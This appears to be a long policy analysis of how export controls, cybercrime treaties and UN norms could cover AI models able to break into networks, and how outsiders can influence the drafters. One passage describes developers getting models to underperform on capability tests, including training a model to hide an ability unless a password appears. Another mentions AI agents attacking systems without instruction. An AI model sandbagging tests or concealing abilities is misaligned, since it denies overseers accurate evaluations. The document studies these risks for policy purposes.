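The obvious thing to control is the file containing a model's weights, since sending it abroad is clearly an export. Officials could list weights as a separate item, which would settle whether they count as software or technology. The entry would probably go alongside those on intrusion software in Category 4 ("Computers") of the UK government's *Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025).

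An entry covering only model weights would miss everyone who uses a model remotely. Requiring a licence for every foreign user wouldn't work either. In June 2026, Anthropic had to switch off two models for all its customers because it could not check their nationality. A narrower option is to control remote access only when the supplier has reduced the model's safeguards for that customer. Few customers get such access, and the developer should know who they are.

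The members would also have to agree that giving this access counts as an export. Bromley and Brockmann found that governments differ on who the exporter is when software runs on a cloud server, and on which part of the transaction requires a licence.

### Training compute

The entry needs a parameter to separate dangerous models from the rest. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, is the easiest to count. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and an inspector can check it against the number of chips and the hours they ran. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American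 non-profit.

A compute threshold goes out of date as developers find more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26, the figure in the abandoned American rule, would age like this:

operations needed after two years = 10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

A developer could then build a model as capable as the ones the drafters had in mind while staying almost 90% below the threshold. After a little over three years, a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 would be enough to match them. If the entry took as long to reach European exporters as the laser rules did, the threshold would be too high by a factor of 2.9 on the day it took effect.

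The threefold figure is an average, and progress is sometimes much faster. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by running it longer on each problem, which doesn't add to its training compute.

Governments could lower the compute threshold regularly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one that would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. In a body that decides by consensus, though, any member could block a change at each meeting. The paper calls compute thresholds an "initial filter" for models that may be high-risk, which seems the right use for them.

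### Tested capability

A test of hacking ability measures something much closer to the harm, but the result depends on who runs the test and how. Mythos Preview, for example, finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a developer that tried once would have had a 70% chance of reporting that the model failed. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success would have been:

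1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

Which models an entry covers also depends on the test network it uses. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's harder test, Zero Energy, so an entry based on that test would not cover it, however well it did on easier networks.

Developers that want to avoid a licence also have a reason to make their models score badly on the test. They could leave the safeguards on, provide poor tools or stop the test early. They could also train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, which researchers have shown is possible. A government institute should therefore run the test, with the safeguards off and a generous budget.

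But few governments have an institute like AISI. Bromley and Brockmann report that smaller states may lack the expertise even to judge exports of ordinary hacking tools, and that one licensing authority was trying to recruit a specialist. Business Standard reports that the White House accord leaves the companies to develop standards at regular meetings.

### Purpose

The conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) define what they ban largely by purpose, an approach lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The chemical convention covers all toxic chemicals "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and this exception applies only if the types and quantities fit those purposes. Under the convention, a town may buy chlorine to clean its water, but an army may not fill bombs with it.

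This wording covers weapons the drafters had never heard of. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the convention's members added such agents to its lists of chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. The general-purpose criterion had already banned the weapon before it was listed. An equivalent AI rule could forbid anyone to develop, hold or supply any kind of model for unauthorised intrusion.

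But purpose is hard to prove. The Soviet Union joined the biological convention and still ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades, partly in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. Proof would often be harder with AI, because a single copy of a general-purpose model is enough for either defence or attack, whereas a tonne of nerve agent has no believable peaceful use. A rule based on purpose also would not cover an attack that nobody intended.

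### A draft entry

The British officials could use training compute to decide which models need testing, and the test to decide which need a licence. Their proposal might read:

> AI models, as follows:
>
> a. Weights of a model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, or of a model adapted from one, if the model passes the intrusion test;
>
> b. Access over a network to a model described in a., if the supplier has reduced the model's safeguards against hacking for the user.
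>
> Note 1. The number of operations in a. falls by two-thirds each year unless the members decide otherwise.
>
> Note 2. The entry does not control weights in the public domain, or transfers for vulnerability disclosure, cyber incident response or testing by a government.
>
> Technical note. A model passes the intrusion test if, with its safeguards switched off, it takes over the reference network without human help in at least one of ten attempts.

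The starting figure is the one in the EU's AI Act, so large developers already have to track it. Under Note 1, it would fall to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years, and no single government could block the reduction. If progress were slower than expected, more harmless models would need testing, but most would not meet the test's criteria and so would need no licence.

The exemptions for reporting flaws and handling incidents copy those that Wassenaar's members added for researchers in 2017. They don't cover everyone who does defensive work. Security companies told Bromley and Brockmann that they are still unsure how the existing controls apply when they write an exploit to test a client's network without reporting a flaw to anyone. Each government could help by issuing a standing authorisation for such work in countries that apply the same controls, as the United States does for many hacking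 tools.

Each Wassenaar member makes its own licensing decisions, so the entry would not set the licence policy. EU rules on sales to armies and police are a useful model. They require governments to refuse a licence when they see a "clear risk" that the item could contribute to serious human rights violations, even if it would only "facilitate" them. Bromley and Brockmann point out that exporters in many countries can challenge a refusal in court, and that the word "facilitate" gives officials more room to refuse, because software's link to an abuse is often indirect.

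Governments could refuse a licence for an AI model if there was a clear risk that the buyer would use it for unauthorised intrusion or let somebody steal it. This should apply to private buyers too. Licences could also require the buyer to keep the weights on secure servers, not pass them on, and report thefts and unexpected attacks.

### What the draft would catch

The entry works best for a *weights transfer*. A developer copying a model like GPT-6.2 Astra from California to a data centre in Norway would need a licence, and would probably get one quickly because Norway is a Wassenaar member. Licensing authorities would examine a transfer to a buyer in a country outside the arrangement more closely. The entry would cover a general-purpose model even if nobody had "specially designed" it for anything. It would not cover small models trained to imitate large ones if their own training stayed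 below the threshold, and it would not bind Chinese developers.

*Remote access* would need a licence only when the supplier had relaxed the safeguards. This would cover, for example, a foreign bank that wanted the less restricted Mythos 5 to test its own defences. It would not cover a criminal who tricked an ordinary chatbot into writing an exploit, or most people who connect ARTEX to a hosted model.

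The entry would not stop an open release, because the rules exempt software in the public domain. The drafters could remove that exemption for new models, but officials would then have to either refuse a licence to publish or give up control of the weights, since anyone could obtain them once published. American developers could challenge a refusal on free-speech grounds, and China could ignore the rule. A government that wants to review releases would do better to pass a domestic law on model safety that applies before publication.

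An *uninstructed attack* would also fall outside the entry. A licence could require a foreign buyer to isolate its test systems, but a company that tests its own model in its own country doesn't need one.

The British proposal would come too late for the December 2026 Plenary. If the members agreed to it in December 2027 and the EU moved as fast as it did with lasers, European exporters would have to comply from about November 2028.

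### Other ways to change the rules

Governments need not wait for Wassenaar. The times in this table are estimates based on how long similar steps have taken.

| Route | Who decides | Votes needed | Realistic time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Wassenaar entry | The 42 members, then each government | Consensus | About 2 years | Any member can block it |
| Guidance on existing wording | Licensing offices; in the EU, the Commission with member states | No formal vote | 6 months to 2 years | Cannot change the wording |
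| Wider catch-all controls | National governments; for EU-wide rules, the Parliament and Council | National procedure; in the EU, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council | Under a year nationally, up to 5 years in the EU | Rarely works against anonymous users |
| Like-minded controls | Each participating government | No joint vote | 6 months to 2 years | Does not bind outsiders such as China |
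| Protocol to the Budapest Convention | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, then each state | Two-thirds of votes cast and a majority of members | 5 years or more | Binds only states that ratify it |
| Pall Mall duties for AI developers | Supporting governments | None; each decides whether to endorse | 1 to 2 years | No penalties |
| Agreed reading of the UN norms | UN members in the Global Mechanism | Consensus | 2 to 6 years, if ever | Not binding |

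*Guidance* could settle practical questions, such as whether retraining a model on exploits or relaxing its safeguards makes it "specially modified". SIPRI recommends such guidance. Writing it would take few resources, but governments have been slow to do so. Bromley and Brockmann found that a British notice from 2015 was still the only national guidance devoted to the intrusion software entries. The EU was working on common guidelines for cloud transfers by January 2025 and had not finished them in March 2026.

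A *catch-all control* may already apply to some sales of model weights. According to the law firm Wikborg Rein, more than half of EU member states require a licence for unlisted dual-use items when the exporter has reasonable grounds to suspect a military use. SIPRI suggests extending such controls to more high-risk destinations and users. One country can extend its controls quickly, as Britain did in 2022, but the EU's last rewrite of its dual-use regulation lasted from 2016 to 2021.

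Bromley and Brockmann suggest that EU governments amend the catch-all for surveillance tools. It currently applies only to items "specially designed" for covert surveillance of people, so it would not cover a general-purpose model, or one that a buyer wanted for shutting down power stations.

*Like-minded controls* are probably the fastest way to put something like the draft entry into force. The EU took only six months in 2025 to turn its members' commitments into law. The United States could begin with the temporary category it used for satellite-image software in 2020. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control in that category once it has identified the technical features of concern. A published rule would also let every developer know where the limit is, which the private letters to Anthropic did not do.

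A *protocol* to the Budapest Convention could cover attacks that an AI agent carries out without being told to. It could require states to punish anyone who runs an AI agent without reasonable precautions, knowing there is a serious risk that it will enter other people's systems. Prosecutors could then ask how OpenAI's staff interpreted the message-board activity they saw in May. But the convention's second protocol took about four years to negotiate, and governments have been slow to ratify it. They would accept a narrow offence more readily than a general ban on carelessness, which could deter legitimate testers.

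The Pall Mall Process could ask AI developers to isolate the systems they use to test hacking ability and to vet customers who want fewer safeguards. Its founders took 14 months to produce a code for states and another 19 to produce guidelines for companies. Duties for AI developers would almost certainly be voluntary, like those in *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States*.

UN members could agree on *what the existing norms mean for AI*. They could say, for instance, that a state should require developers to tell it promptly when an AI agent attacks a foreign system. UN experts took six years to add detailed explanations to the 2015 norms. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, looks at what the cyber talks can teach governments about military AI. The attack on Hugging Face, however, came from a private company's test.

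### Would a new treaty do better?

Nearly all these changes would still let a company build and test a more dangerous model internally. Some campaigners therefore want a treaty on the development of AI itself. The Persuasion opinion article *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that export controls and pre-release tests fall far short, because leading companies are trying to build AI that could overpower national security institutions.

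The draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is the most detailed such proposal. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 ceiling. The researchers chose a low ceiling partly to leave room for more efficient methods.

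The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, where each would have a veto. The director of a technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This process would be far quicker than Wassenaar's yearly cycle.

The treaty would verify the ceiling by controlling chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared sites open to inspectors. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and sales records would help find hidden clusters. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these could let developers improve models without more chips.

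*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a different proposal, Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. The trigger for the pause is a level of ability rather than a fixed amount of compute. The paper argues that such a pact lasts only while each country would still have time to respond after discovering that the other had secretly moved ahead.

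The treaty proposals differ widely on where danger begins. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals from 2024 and 2025, four of which cap the number of operations used to train a model. MIRI's cap is the lowest, at 10^24 operations. One of the others is 10^25 and two are 10^27. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the thousandfold gap between the lowest and highest caps equals more than six years of progress.

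Koopmanschap and Barten also looked at whether inspectors could detect cheating. New chips are fairly easy to track because a handful of companies make the essential parts and equipment, but chips already in use are harder to trace. Researchers at Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work.

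Satellites can usually spot a site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling much like a hotel's or a hospital's. In one set of satellite images, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip level, but missed all four smaller ones.

This is a serious problem for MIRI's low ceiling. If 1,000 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed, they would reach it in:

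10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

A government could therefore break the ceiling in a month at a site too small for satellites to identify, whereas reaching 10^26 operations there would take about eight years. A lower ceiling is safer if everyone obeys it, but much harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single public study and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. They did not assess legal or political obstacles. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

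The MIRI treaty is meant to stop much more powerful AI. It would let people go on using existing models, including any that can already break into networks, so it would do less about hacking than its strictness suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models rather than training them, so inspectors looking for banned training runs might have had no reason to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do catastrophic harm, governments must also control how people run it, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

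A treaty would also take time. The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for one does not exist, and they note that the START nuclear arms treaty of 1991 followed nine years of intermittent talks. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which could include the new US–China incident channel. For hacking by present models, changes to the older rules are therefore more likely to work, especially controls on model weights agreed among like-minded countries and national laws on how companies contain their tests. The case for a treaty is stronger for future models that companies may never release, because export rules cannot limit how powerful those models become.

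### Objections

Security professionals worry about losing tools they need for defence, and many in the industry opposed the June restrictions on Fable and Mythos. A model that can break into a bank can also help the bank find its weak points before attackers do. The draft entry would not cover ordinary chatbots and would exempt the reporting of flaws. It could still hurt a small security firm in a country outside Wassenaar, which might wait months for a licence that a large American competitor doesn't need.

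The draft entry would restrict open research very little, since published weights stay exempt. The MIRI treaty would restrict it much more. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, and governments would ban some research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and that the treaty could make exceptions for safety tests, medical technology and self-driving cars. But officials would have to judge new methods before anyone had tried them at scale, and could easily block one that made models safer.

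Companies and governments also fear falling behind foreign rivals, and a country that acts alone has good reason to. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that both countries would benefit if both held back, although each would still be tempted to cheat. That argument depends on how well each country can verify the other's restraint. Export controls carry less of this risk if allies adopt the same rule and license sales to one another freely, but Chinese suppliers could still win customers elsewhere.

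Poorer countries object instead that others would decide what they may use. Most Wassenaar members are fairly rich, and the MIRI treaty would begin with only two countries on its council. Countries that stayed out of the treaty could not get the chips they needed for large AI projects. Scher and colleagues answer that members could receive security guarantees and access to computing power for permitted uses. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

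Many countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers kept their own weapons and were slow to share technology, so the nuclear precedent is less reassuring than it sounds. Drafters could better address this complaint by writing specific benefits into the rules, such as giving hospitals and banks in every country the same quick route to a defensive licence and paying for experts to help licensing offices that lack them.

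## Who drafts the rules, and where can outsiders take part?

Civil servants, few of whom are AI specialists, draft nearly all of these rules. An outsider who wants different wording has to find out which officials are writing it and reach them before they settle the text.

### The people who write the text

In the export control regimes, licensing officials negotiate alongside government engineers. At Wassenaar they meet in the Experts Group, and a separate General Working Group handles policy, according to the World Trade Organization. The Netherlands chaired the Experts Group in 2026.

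These officials are good at finding a number that separates military products from ordinary ones. When an American advisory committee discussed controls on powerful computers in July 2014, one member said that export control depends on the performance curve having a "knee", a point where it bends sharply. Another replied that without a knee there was nothing left to control, according to the minutes (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee*, 2014). This approach is hard to apply to AI models, because the same model can serve a bank or an intruder. A hacking test like AISI's Zero Energy might reveal a knee, but few licensing offices could run such a test themselves.

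Justice ministry lawyers, prosecutors and police write the cybercrime treaties. They know how to define an offence so that courts in dozens of countries can apply it, and how to get evidence from abroad. They usually begin by asking who committed the act and what that person intended, which doesn't help much when an AI agent acted alone. Few of them are likely to know how developers test agents or what a developer could have foreseen.

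Diplomats draft the rules at the UN. They know two decades of agreed language and what other governments will refuse to sign, but many have no technical staff to advise them. New Zealand told the Global Mechanism's July 2026 plenary that it doesn't always have ready access to outside experts, and Kiribati said it lacked "deep benches of in-house expertise". Both statements are in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript that is not an official record.

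In the EU, European Commission staff draft the rules with experts from the member states. The trade department maintains the dual-use list. The Commission's AI Office, which employs technical specialists and enforces the AI Act, is in a different department, so the officials who know most about testing models would not write an export entry for them.

### Advising the American negotiators

The Wassenaar Arrangement's working meetings are closed. Its *Outreach* page lists two regular briefings in Vienna, but they are for officials from 45 countries outside the regime. A company or research group has to go through a member government.

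The best-documented way for outsiders to take part is through the technical advisory committees that the US Bureau of Industry and Security appoints. The one on information systems covered electronics, computers and telecommunications. The bureau's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) allows up to 60 members, who advise on changes to American and multilateral controls. Members must be American citizens who can qualify for a Secret security clearance, and they are not paid or reimbursed for travel.

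Outsiders could get help from the committee without joining it. In April 2014, the Rechargeable Battery Association warned that one entry might soon cover many ordinary lithium-ion cells. The committee's chair held two conference calls with the association to explain how to write a Wassenaar proposal, and a committee member became its mentor.

That route has since narrowed. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that the Bureau had begun restricting the committees' public sessions. An older version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page lists six committees and shows that the Bureau cancelled all seven meetings planned from mid-October to December 2025. A federal government shutdown that autumn may explain most of the cancellations. By 23 November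 2026, the page listed only two committees, one on emerging technology and a new one on deregulation, and neither had a meeting scheduled. It is unclear why the page no longer listed the information systems committee, whose charter was supposed to last until June 2027.

The emerging technology committee is the obvious one to approach about AI. On 14 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) published a notice of the committee's partly closed meeting on 2 June. Anyone who wanted to follow it online had to get in touch by 27 May, so an outsider who didn't check the official journal between those dates would have missed the chance.

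Public comment is open to far more people, including foreigners, and needs no invitation. The Bureau is accepting comments on its November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres until 19 January 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, so comments can only influence a later revision. In 2015, by contrast, the Bureau asked for comments on its hacking-tool controls while they were still a draft, which it then dropped. Outsiders get no chance to comment on a private letter like the one to Anthropic.

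### A calendar for December 2027

Suppose a London research group has drafted an entry on AI models that can break into well-protected networks. It starts work in December 2026 and wants Wassenaar's members to adopt the entry a year later.

The group has probably missed the American deadline. The 2014 minutes give a "nominal" date of 1 November for proposals to be considered the following year, and in 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted them by 31 August. If the Bureau still keeps to the November date, proposals for 2027 were due a month ago. The group could ask for an exception, but it would do better to start with its own government. In Britain, it would approach the Export Control Joint Unit, which handles export licences.

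| When | Whom the group must reach | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Export Control Joint Unit and AISI | An official agrees to take up the idea, and AISI says whether the test is workable |
| January 2027 | The defence and foreign ministries, and security companies | The group learns who objects and changes the wording |
| February to March | The same officials | Britain submits the proposal to the other members |
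| April to May | Licensing offices in Washington, Paris, Berlin and Tokyo | The Experts Group discusses the text for the first time |
| June to August | Governments that raised objections | Britain negotiates a revised text |
| September | British negotiators, to answer last technical questions | The Experts Group largely settles the wording |
| December 2027 | Nobody, unless a minister is willing to intervene | The Plenary adopts the entry or drops it |

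The months before April are estimates, since Britain's internal deadlines are not public. The evidence for the later months is better. In 2021 the regime planned its first Experts Group meeting for the spring, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Planning New Emerging Tech Controls, Preparing for Virtual Wassenaar Meetings* (2021). During the talks on intrusion software, Inside Defense reported that the result of a September technical meeting was likely to closely match what the Plenary would adopt in December. The last two Plenaries were in the first week of December.

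The group therefore has about three months to find a government sponsor and nine to influence the text. It would have to rely on British diplomats to deal with Russia, which can block the entry at any stage.

An American group aiming for the December 2028 Plenary would have more time. In 2024, the information systems committee put ideas for the next year's proposals on its July agenda, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee; Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2024) scheduled a summary of them for 30 October. If 2027 follows the same schedule, the group would need to discuss its idea with officials by July and submit a draft by 1 November. It might have to do so without the committee's help.

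### Committees in Brussels and Strasbourg

The EU's Dual-Use Coordination Group consists of a Commission chair and a representative from each member state. It consults exporters and others when it thinks this is necessary, but outsiders can't apply for a seat. They can meet some of the same officials informally, for example through the Chaudfontaine Group (2022), which brings together researchers, companies, and European and national officials who work on trade controls. Its eleventh meeting was about the EU's new dual-use regulation.

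The AI Act gives outsiders a much larger role. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose models, with contributions from more than a thousand participants. A scientific panel of independent experts can also formally alert the Commission to a model that may pose a systemic risk. A researcher who finds that a model can hack into hospital systems would therefore probably get the AI Office's attention sooner than that of the officials responsible for the export list.

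Government representatives make up the Council of Europe committee that oversees the Budapest Convention. The committee consulted companies and campaigners in several rounds while drafting the second protocol, and both can attend the Council's regular Octopus conference on cybercrime. Someone who wants a guidance note on AI agents could start by asking their country's delegate to raise it in the committee. Outsiders can lose some access once negotiations begin. Governments moved the drafting of the Council's AI convention into a smaller group without civil society observers, reportedly at the request of the United States.

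### Fifty organisations blocked at the UN

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, sets out a formal procedure for outsiders to take part in the UN's Global Mechanism, where states discuss the cyber norms. Companies, universities and campaign groups apply during an annual window and describe their work. If no state objects, they can take part until the end of a five-year cycle, attending the plenaries and speaking in a session reserved for them. Any state can block an applicant without giving a reason.

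In 2026 organisations could apply from 7 to 30 April, and states had until 20 May to object. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that 92 organisations applied and 50 were blocked, 43 of them by Russia. The EU also counted 50 exclusions but only 70 applicants, which would raise the share blocked from 54% to 71%. The lower total may leave out organisations that already had consultative status at the UN. The chair, Egriselda López, spoke to all eight objecting states but could not get any of the excluded organisations admitted before the plenary.

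Russia's delegate told the plenary that outsiders must take part objectively and without politicising the talks, and that none of the organisations Russia had blocked met this standard. The delegate said some had made unfounded political claims about who was behind cyberattacks and others had spread propaganda against particular countries. Nicaragua argued that groups which campaign against certain states would struggle to be impartial. China said it supported outside participation in principle, as long as everyone followed the agreed procedure.

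Under the rules, outsiders should stay apolitical and any state can object, but states should use objections "judiciously". That is hard to reconcile with 43 objections from one country. Poland said that a University of Łódź research centre on Russia's list had made no accusations of the kind Russia described. Britain pointed out that six of the organisations had taken part in the previous UN talks. Security companies routinely name suspected attackers, so Russia's standard could exclude many of the people who know most about attacks.

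European governments also used the procedure. On behalf of the EU, Estonia objected to Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and published its reasons. Estonia said the company's group held a licence from Russia's security service, the FSB, reportedly supported the FSB as a client, and was under EU sanctions. Russia complained that its organisations had been shut out without explanation. Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian applicants, though Germany mentioned only one EU objection. At least one Russian group, the National Association for International Information Security (NAIIS, 2026), received its approval on 1 June.

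The United States, which objected to nobody, compared the result to an agricultural convention without farmers. Kiribati said that small states depend on outside experts and can't address a concern if the objecting state doesn't explain it. Hakmeh and Kaspar, whose organisations were among those blocked, argue that advice has less influence once governments have a text. More than 30 organisations and experts, including Microsoft, asked states to explain their objections and reconsider them in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026).

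Excluded organisations can still send written submissions for the Mechanism's website and join the chair's informal meetings. The Association for Progressive Communications, or APC (2026), a network of digital rights groups, used one of these meetings on 17 July to offer to help governments put the norms into practice. On 22 July, during the plenary week, the campaign group Access Now raised AI security, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026).

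The Mechanism's two thematic groups, due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, may be more useful to AI researchers. Canada, Britain and several others say the objections don't apply to the groups because their meetings are informal. China, Iran and Cuba say the plenary rules should apply to the groups too. China's delegate warned that looser rules would make the groups little more than workshops, and that governments would not trust their conclusions. UNIDIR reports that López has also been assembling a pool of experts to brief the groups. A researcher with contacts in a sympathetic government could ask it for a nomination, although Iran wants to limit the pool to accredited organisations.

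### Companies and independent researchers

Britain and France did not face vetoes when they consulted on the Pall Mall guidelines for companies. Panagiotopoulos reports that they received 68 responses, 27 of them (about 40%) from private industry. No public breakdown shows how many of the others came from independent researchers. The companies gave the drafters information that outsiders could hardly have supplied, including how unevenly sellers check their customers, but the guidelines were meant to restrain some of these companies.

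Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, complained that the organisers consulted civil society in an "ad hoc and unsystematic" way and always seemed to bring it in at the last minute. Diplomats replied that international demand for quick action was strong and that everyone faced the same tight deadlines. But a company with a legal department can meet a tight deadline more easily than a small charity that helps spyware victims.

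Companies have had a more direct influence on export lists. In early 2012, makers of a type of programmable chip proposed replacing a technical measure that had caused them trouble, and Wassenaar's members adopted the change that December. In 2014, an engineer from Analog Devices presented the American committee with a proposal to relax controls on converters, chips that turn signals such as radio waves into digital data. His presentation included market figures, a table of new thresholds and a warning about subsidised Chinese competitors. In 2019, the committee discussed the next year's Wassenaar proposals at chipmaker Qualcomm's offices, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Partially Closed Meeting* (2019).

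Most of the ideas the committee discussed in 2014 would have loosened or clarified controls. One was to delete an entry because members believed the software it described did not exist. The minutes don't show how often governments rejected such ideas, but companies don't always get what they want. For example, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 despite Nvidia's objections.

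Academics have less access to these committees than they used to. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* described members as coming from industry, academia and government. The Bureau's current page mentions only industry and government. Unpaid travel to Washington is also a bigger burden for a university group than for a chipmaker.

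Human rights campaigners and security researchers from outside industry have still changed the Wassenaar list's entries on hacking tools. But large companies supported the researchers because both wanted a narrower control. A group that wants to add AI models to the list would be asking companies to accept a new burden, so it could not count on the kind of help the battery makers received.

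## What persuades drafters to act on a threat that has not yet arrived?

An outsider who reaches the right officials in time still has to persuade them to write a rule against a harm nobody has yet suffered. The best-known account of how experts do this is political scientist Peter Haas's 1992 article on "epistemic communities" in *International Organization*. These communities are networks of recognised experts who share values, a view of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt.

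Haas argued that officials turn to networks of experts when they don't understand a problem well enough to know what is in their country's interest. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international bodies, where they can write their ideas into policy. He had found that Mediterranean governments that gave marine scientists a role took stronger measures against pollution than those that did not.

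### Arms control without a nuclear war

Emanuel Adler's study of nuclear arms control, published in the same issue, is probably the best case for the theory, because the experts were warning about a kind of war that had never happened. From the late 1950s, a network of American scientists and strategists worked out, mostly from theory, when one nuclear power might attack another. They concluded that the danger rose if either side believed it could strike first and survive the retaliation. Missile defences could therefore make war more likely, because a country with good defences might risk an attack. Its rival would also build more missiles to get through them.

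Members of the network joined President Kennedy's administration in 1961, and others argued the point with Soviet scientists at private conferences. In 1967, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara made the same argument to Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin, who was unconvinced. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites.

The main objection is that states take expert advice only when it suits them. Missile defences were very expensive and didn't work well, and the Soviet Union had reason to fear that the Americans would build better ones. Both governments might have signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without hearing the experts' theory. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller countries' missiles, although the theory hadn't changed.

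Adler accepts that politicians choose which experts to listen to. His case is still some evidence of expert influence, because in 1967 Kosygin thought that missile defences served Soviet interests, and by 1972 his government had agreed to limit them. Experts seem to have most influence while a government is still working out what it wants. Officials may not yet know what they want to do about attacks by AI agents that nobody instructed, but they already know that they want access to the most capable models. AI researchers also disagree about where the danger begins, with proposed limits on training compute differing by a factor of a thousand, so they hardly form an epistemic community in Haas's sense.

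### Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

States have tried to regulate two kinds of weapons early under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the convention as a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. For more than a decade, they have also discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, but they have not agreed on binding limits.

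Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea of a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together eye doctors, laser scientists and military lawyers to study what the weapons would do to soldiers. By 1995, the United States had several laser programmes and a Chinese company was advertising a blinding weapon. The United States had opposed a ban, but changed its policy that September after campaigners pointed out that cheap lasers could blind American troops. The convention's members adopted the ban in October.

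The drafters kept the ban narrow. It covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies could keep lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident.

Experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and governments set up a formal expert group in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018) reports that Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed work on a treaty and wanted to explore the weapons' possible "advantages". All but Australia were leading developers of these weapons. In 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did most to block negotiations (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021).

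The expert group has also found autonomous weapons hard to define. The group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) points out that such weapons can include tanks, submarines and missile defences as well as drones.

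Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Nearly 100 of the 128 members supported negotiating a binding ban (Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026), but the United States and others objected. Russia held up the formal sessions by refusing to accept the agenda. According to the German news report *ROUNDUP/Regeln für Killerroboter*, Brazil's ambassador said that some people were hiding behind Russia.

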